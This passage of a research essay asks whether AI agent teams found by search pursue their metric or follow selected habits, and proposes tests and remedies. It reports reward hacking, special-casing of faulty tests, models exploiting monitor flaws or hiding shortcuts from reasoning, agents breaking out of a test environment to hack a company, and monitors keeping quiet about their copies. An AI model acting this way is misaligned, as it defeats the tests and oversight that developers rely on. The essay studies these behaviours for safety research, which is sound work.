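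The public and private scores often ranked agents differently. Across all three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that the outer loop graded and rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score. A loop that selected by the public score would probably have kept some of them. Selecting by the private score favours inner agents whose ways of raising the public score also work on unseen data. It doesn't make the private score the inner agent's objective, and the inner agent never sees that score.

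This could explain the fall in reward hacking, since the outer loop discards agents whose gains on public data disappear on private data. But the researchers couldn't identify which rewrites were responsible. A more skilful agent might also find more real speed-ups and so rely less on fragile ones, even if its aim stayed the same.

The two objectives became less distinct during the run because the outer loop put information about its own metric into the agent it produced. The final agent's instructions to the language model include a reminder that private data will decide its score and a direction to prefer solutions that should work on that data. The inner agent can now plan for the private score, although it still can't use that score to guide its search.

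Other parts of the evolved code are less informative about aims than they look. One rule lowers the score of any solution far from the median of the best few, apparently to avoid lucky results. If the penalty were half the distance from the median, scores of 90, 80 and 70 would become 85, 80 and 65, and the same solution would win. When the researchers replayed the actual rule on the benchmark runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

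Another rewrite repaired a scoring program that failed every test case in a task whenever one case crashed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. However, the repair would also tend to raise the agent's grade, so we would expect it from a proposer trying to raise the grade as well as from one trying to make the test fair.

The researchers also gave the agent from step 47 the outer agent's job and had it rewrite a copy of itself. Over three runs of 50 steps, the best grade averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent did the rewriting. Three runs are too few to tell which agent is better at rewriting. But the experiment shows that the same code can search by the public score in one role and by the private grade in the other, depending on which number it receives.

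## How can one test whether a team pursues the metric?

Watching a team work on the tasks from its own training or search can't show whether it pursues the metric. The outer process kept the team because it scored well on those tasks, which it would do whether or not it pursued the metric. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even an observer who knows an agent's goal, and has watched it for as long as they like, may be unable to predict its choices once conditions change.

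In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment A, which has helped 40% of patients, and treatment B, which has helped 60%. Then patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two beliefs about how blood pressure affects the treatments fit the earlier results equally well. Under one, A now helps 20% of patients and B helps 80%, while under the other, A helps 80% and B helps 40%. The observer can't tell which belief the AI holds, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

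A useful test therefore has to change the conditions. A team that pursues the metric may still choose badly after the change because it is wrong about what now raises the metric, so experimenters need to make sure the team can find out how the change affects its score.

### Separate the metric from its usual companions

The most direct test puts the team in situations where pursuing the metric requires different actions from pursuing the things that usually accompany it. Turner's test works this way. Under it, a system qualifies as a reward optimizer only if it chooses reward without the task in more than 70% of varied cases.

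For the bug-report team, each trial could leave enough time for only one of two jobs: a sound repair that the company won't count as a closed report, or paperwork that closes a report without repairing anything. A team that pursues the closure rate should do the paperwork, while a team with a habit of repairing bugs should do the repair.

A team can also pass this test out of habit. The editor's old rule of writing off any bug that the tester can't reproduce also closes reports without repairs, so it could push the team past 70% without any agent considering the metric. Experimenters therefore also need trials in which the team's known habits lower the score, for instance because the score now counts repairs but not written-off reports.

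Turner excludes systems that someone instructed to seek reward, which is too strict for a team produced by a search process. If the search wrote "raise the share of reports closed" into the prompts, and the team keeps raising that share as conditions change, the team is pursuing the metric, whatever the reason.

A system that pursues a goal can also pursue things that usually accompany it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-oss-20B move through small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs.

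### When 14 of 20 trials follow the metric

Results like these call for care with the statistics. Suppose a pursuing team would follow the metric in 90% of trials and a team running on habit would do so in 10%. Experimenters run 20 independent trials, and the team follows the metric in 14. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

(0.9¹⁴ × 0.1⁶) / (0.1¹⁴ × 0.9⁶) = 9⁸ ≈ 43 million.

If habit and pursuit were the only possibilities, someone who had thought habit a million times more likely would now have to consider pursuit about 98% likely. But neither explains the result well, since even a pursuing team would produce exactly 14 successes less than 1% of the time.

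| Hypothesis | Probability of exactly 14 in 20 |
|---|---|
| Habit: follows the metric in 10% of trials | 0.00000002% |
| Pursuit: follows it in 90% | 0.9% |
| Mixture: follows it in 70% | 19% |
| Unknown rate, all rates equally likely beforehand | 4.8% |

The 70% mixture fits about 22 times better than pursuit, but the comparison is a little unfair because 70% is the rate that best fits the data. The hypothesis in the last row uses no rate chosen this way and still fits more than five times better than pursuit.

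A team could score 70% by pursuing the metric in three quarters of the trials and following habit in the rest. If 15 trials concerned the company's usual software and five concerned payroll, we would expect 13.5 successes in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The experimenters should look at which six trials failed before running more. If the failures are scattered across both groups, other explanations become more likely, such as one agent that pursues the metric but can't always determine what the team does. Since 14 of 20 is exactly 70%, the team would just miss Turner's threshold, though with so few trials its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

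### Change what the members believe the metric to be

If a team pursues the metric, its behaviour should change when its members come to believe that the company measures something else. If it acts out of habit, the new belief should make little difference.

Announcing the change in the prompts is easy, but agents may treat the announcement as an instruction or suspect a test. Finetuning on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, is safer, but the model has to act on the new belief as well as recite it. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, models answered direct questions about the new belief correctly but often failed to use it in their work.

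Experimenters could prepare two copies of each team member. One copy learns that the company counts closed reports while its managers prefer confirmed repairs, and the other learns the reverse. The experimenters would then swap the copies in one role at a time, and finally in all three, to compare how often the team closes a report without repairing anything.

Suppose the result differs between the two beliefs by 2 percentage points when only the writer's belief changes, 3 when only the tester's does, 45 when only the editor's does, and 50 when all three change. The editor is then steering the result almost alone. If each change by itself had almost no effect but changing all three moved the result by 50 points, the agents would seem to need one another's cooperation. The experimenters should also read the messages, because an editor with a new belief may tell the others about it.

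If nothing changes in any condition, the documents may not have worked. If the agents share weights, the experimenters must also run a separate copy of the model for the changed role, or they will change every agent.

### Remove a member and see what the others do

One can test whether a team pursues the metric by removing an agent, or sending its messages elsewhere, and seeing whether the others restore the score by new means. Flint's builders similarly show that they are aiming at a finished house when they rebuild a wall someone has knocked down. If a team that pursued closures lost its tester, the writer might start running the tests. In a team that acted out of habit, the editor might keep waiting for reports that never arrive, or treat the silence as "cannot reproduce".

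If the score never falls after an agent is removed, that agent may have contributed nothing of its own, so the steady score is not evidence that the team pursues the metric. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) reports that agents with role descriptions made as different as possible still overlapped by 58.3% in function, and that only 34.2% of their turns matched the assigned role. Having the agents reflect on their own work reduced the overlap only to 47.1%. With that much duplication, a team's score can stay the same after a removal even if no agent adapts.

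The experimenters therefore need to see the score fall and recover, and to trace the recovery to something the remaining agents had not been doing. They should also search the harness for a prewritten fallback, such as a rule to run the tests automatically when the tester doesn't answer, because that would be another selected heuristic. The nightly workflow search has to be off during the experiment, or it may produce the recovery.

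A failure to recover is also ambiguous, because the writer may lack permission to run tests, or the team may have no memory between reports and have to discover the problem again each time. In the closest experiment to this test, So and colleagues swapped in roles and message routes from other teams, but they measured accuracy rather than whether the agents found new ways of working.

### Compare gains on search tasks and held-out tasks

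An edit that makes a team better at its work in general should help on held-out tasks about as much as on the tasks used in the search. An edit that fits the search tasks too closely should not. Yu and colleagues turn this into a number by taking a harness C, making one edit to produce C⁺, and calculating

gap = [s_search(C⁺) − s_search(C)] − [s_held(C⁺) − s_held(C)],

where s is the share of tasks on which the agent's code both works and resists attack. Suppose an edit raises the score on search tasks from 50% to 70%. If the held-out score falls from 50% to 48%, the gap is 20 − (−2) = 22 points. If the held-out score rises to 68%, the gap is only 2.

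A single measurement of the gap is very noisy. Yu and colleagues use 30 search tasks and 60 held-out ones. With these task counts, the gap has a standard error of about 16 points if all four scores are near 50% and their errors are independent. Using the same tasks for C and C⁺ should reduce the error, and repeating the runs also reduces it.

Because held-out tests are expensive, Yu and colleagues first have a language model read each edit and rate the risk that it is too narrow. The judge doesn't see the failures that prompted the edit, since knowing about a real failure makes almost any repair look principled. To check the judge, they plant narrow edits of their own in five harnesses. There are 11 kinds, at three levels of subtlety:

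- **Visible in the text.** The code checks for particular task names, or a prompt names a crash type from the search tasks.
- **Hidden in the structure.** The code branches on a combination of file type and crash type that occurs only in the search tasks, or uses a retry limit tuned to them.
- **Hidden in the reasoning.** A prompt contains advice that is true only for the mix of crashes in the search tasks, or the harness disables any code an attack could reach, so that security improves at the expense of function.

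Four further edits look narrow but are general. One is a benchmark-specific tool that builds the program and tests it against a real attack. A judge that rejects these edits is too strict. The design also uses the gap formula to check the labels of the subtlest planted edits and the harmless lookalikes. Yu and colleagues give no detection rates, so it is unclear how well the judge works.

The gap identifies narrow habits, but this only partly answers the original question, because generally useful habits produce no gap and a lack of skill can produce a large one. Planting known cases could improve the other tests too. Before removing agents from a team with unknown aims, experimenters could try the procedure on one team they had built to track closures and another they had built from fixed rules.

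### Look inside the network and between the agents

A more ambitious approach is to look for the search itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The training method had no model of the world and no planning procedure. Bush and colleagues count the network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

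To find plans, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether and from which direction the player would next step onto it. Another predicted whether and in which direction a box would next leave it. Both predicted far better than probes that read only the board. Together, their predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

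Some of the evidence that the network evaluates plans is visual. In some puzzles, the decoded plan starts with an obvious route that won't work and then changes to a longer one that does. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five moves, the decoded plans also became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the time to search.

Finally, they edited the network's plans in puzzles made to have a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the network's internal numbers so that it would represent the long route as its plan. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. The percentages below show how often the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

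| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random control | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random control | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence of an inner optimizer. It doesn't show whether the network plans to get reward or to put boxes on targets, because solving the puzzle does both.

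In a team, part of any plan may be in the messages, so the equivalent of a probe would be a classifier that predicts from the tester's notes whether a report will be closed. But the receiver may ignore information in a message, so the experimenters would also have to edit the notes. They could replace "this will pass the tests, but the company won't count it" with "this will fail a test, but the company will count it", and change nothing else. If the writer and editor consistently prefer the fixes that count, the exchange is steering towards closures. If they prefer the fixes that pass, the team's objective is passing tests.

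Any message can change what the receiver does, whatever it contains. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) measures this effect in pairs of agents that exchange internal numbers instead of text. It compares the real message with no message and with one that the sender produced for a different problem. On one set of maths problems, real messages raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points, but messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.33. On another set, receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.17 points and the relevant content restored 5.17, so the net change was only −1 point.

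Other experiments add more controls. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) freezes a coordinator's work at 959 points and then delivers its message unchanged, masked, replaced by neutral text of the same length, under another sender's name, or after the receiver has committed to an action. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) swaps a single fact on the sender's side and checks whether the receiver's answer changes to match. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) is the most similar to the Sokoban experiment. It finds a direction inside the receiver that separates cooperative messages from selfish ones, and intervenes on it while two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

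### Measure how well a goal predicts behaviour

Instead of a yes or no, one can ask how much the assumption of a goal helps to predict what a system does. MacDermott and his co-authors proposed a measure of this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. For a goal U, they consider a range of imaginary agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence, and that otherwise act as randomly as possible. They take the one that best predicts the real system and calculate

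MEG_U = E[Σ (log q(d) − log(1/k))],

where q(d) is the probability that the imaginary agent gives to the system's actual decision d, and k is the number of options. The measure is therefore the improvement over random guessing.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. If each of the bug-report team's 20 trials was a choice between two options, the team would score only 0.08 for following the metric in 14 of them.

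A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. More importantly for teams, the measure applies only to the conditions in which the system was observed. If closed reports and contented customers always occur together, a team scores the same for both goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that changing the conditions experimentally might separate the true goal from the spurious one. The result also depends on which variables the experimenters choose, and a low score may only mean that they measured the wrong ones.

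Later work tries to separate goal-directedness from skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score).

In one of their tasks, a model measures blocks with an inaccurate ruler and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. If random choices would give a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm, and the model's actual tower is 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.75. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements than when measuring was their only task. Those models are now old, but the method would be useful for teams. Experimenters could test each member separately and estimate what the team could achieve if every member used its abilities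 fully, so that they don't mistake a lack of skill for a failure to pursue the metric.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They ask whether a mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also put two mice in the grid, each watching the other as it decides. The causal diagram then contains loops, which the measure doesn't allow, and the standard game-theoretic remedies become exponentially harder as the number of possible decisions grows. If a team's agents take turns, laying out their messages in order avoids the loops, but the number of possible conversations is still enormous. Treating the whole team as one decision-maker, as Jørgensen and colleagues do, makes the problem smaller but can't show which member is responsible.

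### What researchers have tried on whole teams

Researchers have fully run only one of these tests on whole teams and harnesses, the comparison between search tasks and new ones. The swaps by So and colleagues cover part of the removal test. Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs only in single models, Arghal and colleagues used one agent in their experiment with the useless key, and Bush and colleagues studied a single network. Most of the message experiments involved two agents.

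Results from single models may not carry over to teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents which behave well alone can behave worse in a team. In teams, they were less likely to check for safety problems in the system as a whole, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as somebody else's responsibility. The size of the effect depended on the task. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap between individual and team behaviour on one task and the smallest on another.

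Making one agent responsible for safety reliably helped, but having the agents criticize each other's work did not. If an agent's role can change its behaviour, a model that ignores its grader when tested alone might still pursue the closure rate once someone makes it the team's editor.

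## What goes wrong when the two optimizers are confused?

Confusing the two optimizers often does no harm. A manager who thinks the bug-report team "wants to close reports" will correctly predict most of what the team does in a day. In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) explained why such talk works, using the example of a chess computer. A person can predict the computer's moves by tracing what its circuits will do (the physical stance), by following its program (the design stance), or by assuming it has certain goals and information and working out the most rational move (the intentional stance). Against a strong program, the intentional stance is a person's best hope, because the other two methods are far too slow.

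Dennett claimed only that ascribing desires to the computer gives good predictions, not that the computer really has them. He expected this to work wherever there is reason to think a design is close to optimal for some purpose, and he counted natural selection as such a reason. A search that kept the best of 200 teams is a similar reason, at least for reports like those in the search.

The same assumption limits the method. Predictions from the intentional stance fail wherever the design has a weakness, and a team found by search is likely to have weaknesses in situations where the search never scored it. The table compares the bug-report team with two imaginary teams, one that aims to close reports and one that aims to fix bugs.

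| Situation | Pursues closures | Pursues repairs | The actual team |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester reproduces the bug and the writer can fix it | Fixes and closes | Fixes and closes | Fixes and closes |
| The tester can't reproduce the bug | Closes | Asks the customer for details | Closes |
| The same, but customers now reopen such reports, and reopened reports don't count | Asks for details | Asks for details | Closes |
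| The tester reproduces the bug, but no fix works | Closes on a pretext | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

In the first two rows, the manager's description fits. In the third, the manager will wait for a change of habit that won't happen. In the fourth, the team doesn't close a bug that it could easily close, because its rule covers only bugs that the tester can't reproduce.

Dennett recommended the intentional stance for someone playing against a computer and the design stance for someone redesigning it. The software company needs the design stance because it has to decide what to change, and for that it needs to know what is in the prompts and code.

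### Crediting the team with the metric

If the company believes the team aims at the closure rate, it may expect the team to adapt on its own when the metric changes, and so leave the editor's old rule in place. It may also keep the change secret for fear that the team will work around it, although a team that runs on habit would not act differently if it knew.

Confusing the two optimizers also leads to too much trust in a good metric. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests, one of them wrong. A prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the wrong ones, and it did so in 28% of its answers. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, removed the prompt and trained the model on them. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often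 than before. When they left the prompt in place during training, it cheated less.

The reasoning that came before the answers probably explains this. Every solution was honest, but half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests and 32% stated an intention to pass them, and training strengthened that reasoning too. The experiment used only 146 training examples and one kind of task, and Azarbal and colleagues think this effect is almost certainly not why commercial models cheat today. Still, it shows that scoring every outcome correctly isn't always enough to prevent cheating.

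The fear that a team will resist changes and gather resources usually rests on the instrumental convergence thesis. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, some things, such as resources and continued operation, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that these things would help with many goals ("Goal Realization") from the claim that many agents would pursue them ("Goal Pursuit").

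Goal Realization can be true of a team with no goals. Extra test machines would help the bug-report team close reports, whether or not any agent has worked this out. Goal Pursuit requires something in the team to have a goal, recognize that more machines would serve it, and try to get them for that reason. A fixed habit involves none of this, so the argument doesn't apply to a team that has only habits.

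Thorstad mentions that arguments for Goal Pursuit often assume agents that have and optimize goals, but he focuses on a different gap. Even a real agent has several goals. Money would help him with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. It takes a further argument to show that an agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much unless one knows the agent's final goals, because without them one can't always rank its options by how much power they give. He thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

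### Convergence without a planner

A weaker kind of convergence needs no inner optimizer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates it with Pac-Man, who can die at once or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and death has the highest value in only two, so an agent that maximizes value survives in the other four. But an agent that picks an outcome at random also survives two thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes involve surviving.

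Their general condition is retargetability. Let A be death, B the two outcomes in which Pac-Man survives, and f the probability of each under a setting θ, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ, such as swapping the values of death and the cherry, for which

f(B | θ) < f(A | θ) implies f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

for every θ. Each setting that favours death then has a partner that favours survival, so at least as many arrangements of the values favour survival as favour death. If two different swaps work and never lead to the same setting, at least twice as many do.

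Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the policy it produces. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, changing the reward couldn't redirect an older training algorithm called DQN, because it couldn't produce an agent that left the first room under any reward. Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores far more, is probably highly retargetable.

The software company could likewise rerun its workflow search to optimize for speed or customer satisfaction instead of closures. If reserving test machines early helps with most such metrics, most of the searches will return teams that do so, and those teams need not contain any reasoning about why it helps.

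This result doesn't establish that trained agents will scheme for resources. When Turner and Tadepalli predict that advanced training will produce agents that seek power over people, they speculate that such agents optimize internal goals and that different rewards give agents different goals, so their prediction assumes an inner optimizer. They admit in a footnote that they are speaking loosely when they treat reward functions as descriptions of a trained agent's goals.

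Thorstad objects to this style of counting in an earlier theorem by Turner and others. If programmers replaced the single "shut down" state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave, the theorem would imply that most reward functions favour going there. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that these states are much alike, but then the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. Counting also shows only what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour, which may differ from what its actual values favour.

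### Crediting the team with nothing

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a team with no such aim is safe. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where there were many, then cut down the forest in new surroundings. A third earned reward when few unwatered tomatoes were visible, so it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad notes that many such examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to a catastrophe. But these examples show that hoarding and concealment can arise without a plan to gain power.

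Suppose the software company has 12 test machines. During the search, each candidate team had them all to itself, so a rule to reserve four every morning saved time and kept no machines from other teams. After deployment, three teams with this rule take all 12 machines. If each team uses only one machine at a time, nine sit idle while a fourth team has none.

Faults can go unreported in a similar way. The editor sends back any fix whose test report lists a failure, so a tester that lists fewer failures helps the team close more bug reports. A search that scores prompts by the number of bug reports closed may therefore favour one that tells the tester to "list only failures related to the reported bug". If one fix in ten breaks something else in the program, customers will discover the new faults before the company does, even though no agent has tried to hide them.

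A habit produced by the search can even look like self-defence. Suppose some runs crashed during the search, so the winning harness saves its prompts and restores them every morning. If an engineer deletes the editor's rule, it will be back the next day. Unlike an agent that wanted to protect the rule, the harness would restore a spelling mistake too, and the engineer can keep the rule from returning by editing the saved copy.

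Agents trained by reinforcement learning may do more than follow habits. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned many hacking strategies and a weak drive to use them, but no general disposition to misbehave. By contrast, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and deliberately take misaligned actions for high reward. A company that assumes its agents only follow rules could miss such drives and deliberate choices. It could also miss a search in the team's own code, such as picking the highest-rated of 64 drafts, which can go wrong even if every agent just follows instructions.

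### Where to apply the remedy

Because the optimizer can be in different places, a sensible remedy may have no effect.

| Where the optimizer is | What to change | A fix that misses |
|---|---|---|
| The outer process, still running | Change the metric, test new versions on held-out tasks before accepting them, or stop the loop | Deleting a bad rule by hand, since the next search may bring it back |
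| A loop inside the team that scores drafts | Repair the evaluator or compare fewer drafts | Changing the company's metric while the old evaluator still picks the drafts |
| A member that seeks reward | Retrain or replace that member | Changing the message routes and leaving its aim alone |
| Nowhere at run time: the behaviour is a selected heuristic | Rewrite the rule and measure again | Announcing a new metric and waiting for the team to adapt |

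Held-out tests become unreliable if a loop uses them too often. Suppose the company's nightly search proposes one useless edit each night, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. After 100 nights, about five useless edits will have passed. The company therefore needs a steady supply of new reports for the test. Redwood Research gives similar advice about training. Developers can detect reward hacking by keeping some high-quality checks out of training, but they lose this ability if they later train on all of them.

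Retraining a member can also cause problems. *Steering RL Training* reports that penalizing attempts a monitor flagged as cheating reduced cheating more than screening them out did. When the monitor was inaccurate, however, penalties also did more damage to coding performance. In some cases, the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

The company might instead have one agent monitor another that runs on the same weights, but the monitor's usefulness can depend on what it aims at. Redwood Research expects an agent that seeks reward for its current episode to report its copy's misbehaviour, since it gains nothing by covering it up. An agent that aims to stay in use might keep quiet, because a report could lead the company to withdraw them both.

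### Millidge and Turner

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2026 that "reward hacking" is a misleading name for misspecified reward. In his view, the model is doing what developers trained it to do, and they dislike the result because the reward doesn't capture what they want. He thinks the behaviour they do want is often a temporary stopping point, that stronger training will find the higher-scoring cheat, and that patching loopholes one at a time will eventually fail.

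Millidge's main example is an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked an outside company. He says the agents lacked files they needed for the task, had no way to object, and faced a verifier that couldn't distinguish an honest answer from a stolen one. He recommends letting an agent appeal by submitting evidence that a task is impossible, along with its estimate p of the probability that a judge will uphold the appeal. The agent's penalty would be (1 − p)² if the judge upholds the appeal and p² if not, a formula known as the Brier score.

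Suppose only 20% of an agent's appeals are justified. If it always claims to be 90% sure, its average penalty is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65. If it gives the honest figure of 20%, the average penalty is 0.16, so exaggerating increases its penalty.

Millidge also suggests having verifiers learn from past hacks, asking agents to confess after each task, and auditing some runs at random. He accepts that every verifier can fail and that a schemer could learn to work around the whole system.

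Turner asks what training has built inside the model. Looking back on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, he argued that it matters why a model chose an action, as well as which action it chose. One reader accepted that training strengthens the reasoning a model wrote down, but doubted that it necessarily strengthens the computation that produced the answer. Training moves the weights towards whatever makes the same words more likely, and that could be a different computation.

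A paper from Turner's group, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026), applies his approach. The researchers generate answers with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model as though it had given those answers to a prompt that permits misbehaviour. This kept models from learning to write special cases for incorrect tests or to overwrite their evaluation functions, even though the flawed reward stayed the same.

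Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "reward hacking". *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that the term covers two phenomena, and that one can occur without the other. If it means exploiting a flawed training reward, Millidge is right by definition. If it also covers a model that writes special cases for incorrect tests after training only on honest answers, a flawed score for outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Millidge could reply that a complete specification would cover the reasoning too, but the Gemini episode shows that penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

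Another experiment by Turner's group suggests that improving the reward works well when it is possible, and that changing the training prompts helps when it isn't. The researchers trained a small model with a reward based on a lie detector. When the detector caught 70% of lies, ordinary training made the model much more deceptive, while recontextualized training kept deception low. When it caught 95%, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, slightly better than the 6.0% with recontextualization.

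The two also agree on more than their slogans suggest. Millidge's last proposal is to discard the agent trained by reinforcement learning, label its attempts as honest or hacked, and train a fresh model on the labelled record. Users could then ask the new model for honest work. This proposal makes sense only if what training leaves in the model matters. Like recontextualization, the plan changes the text that accompanies each attempt when a model trains on it.

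The company could apply both kinds of advice to the bug-report team. Following Millidge, it would let the editor mark a report as impossible to resolve, with evidence, so that the editor no longer has to choose between closing the report and sending it back. Following Turner, it would inspect what the search built. Recontextualization doesn't apply here because the search changed no weights, but anyone who opens the editor's prompt can read the rule about bugs that the tester can't reproduce.
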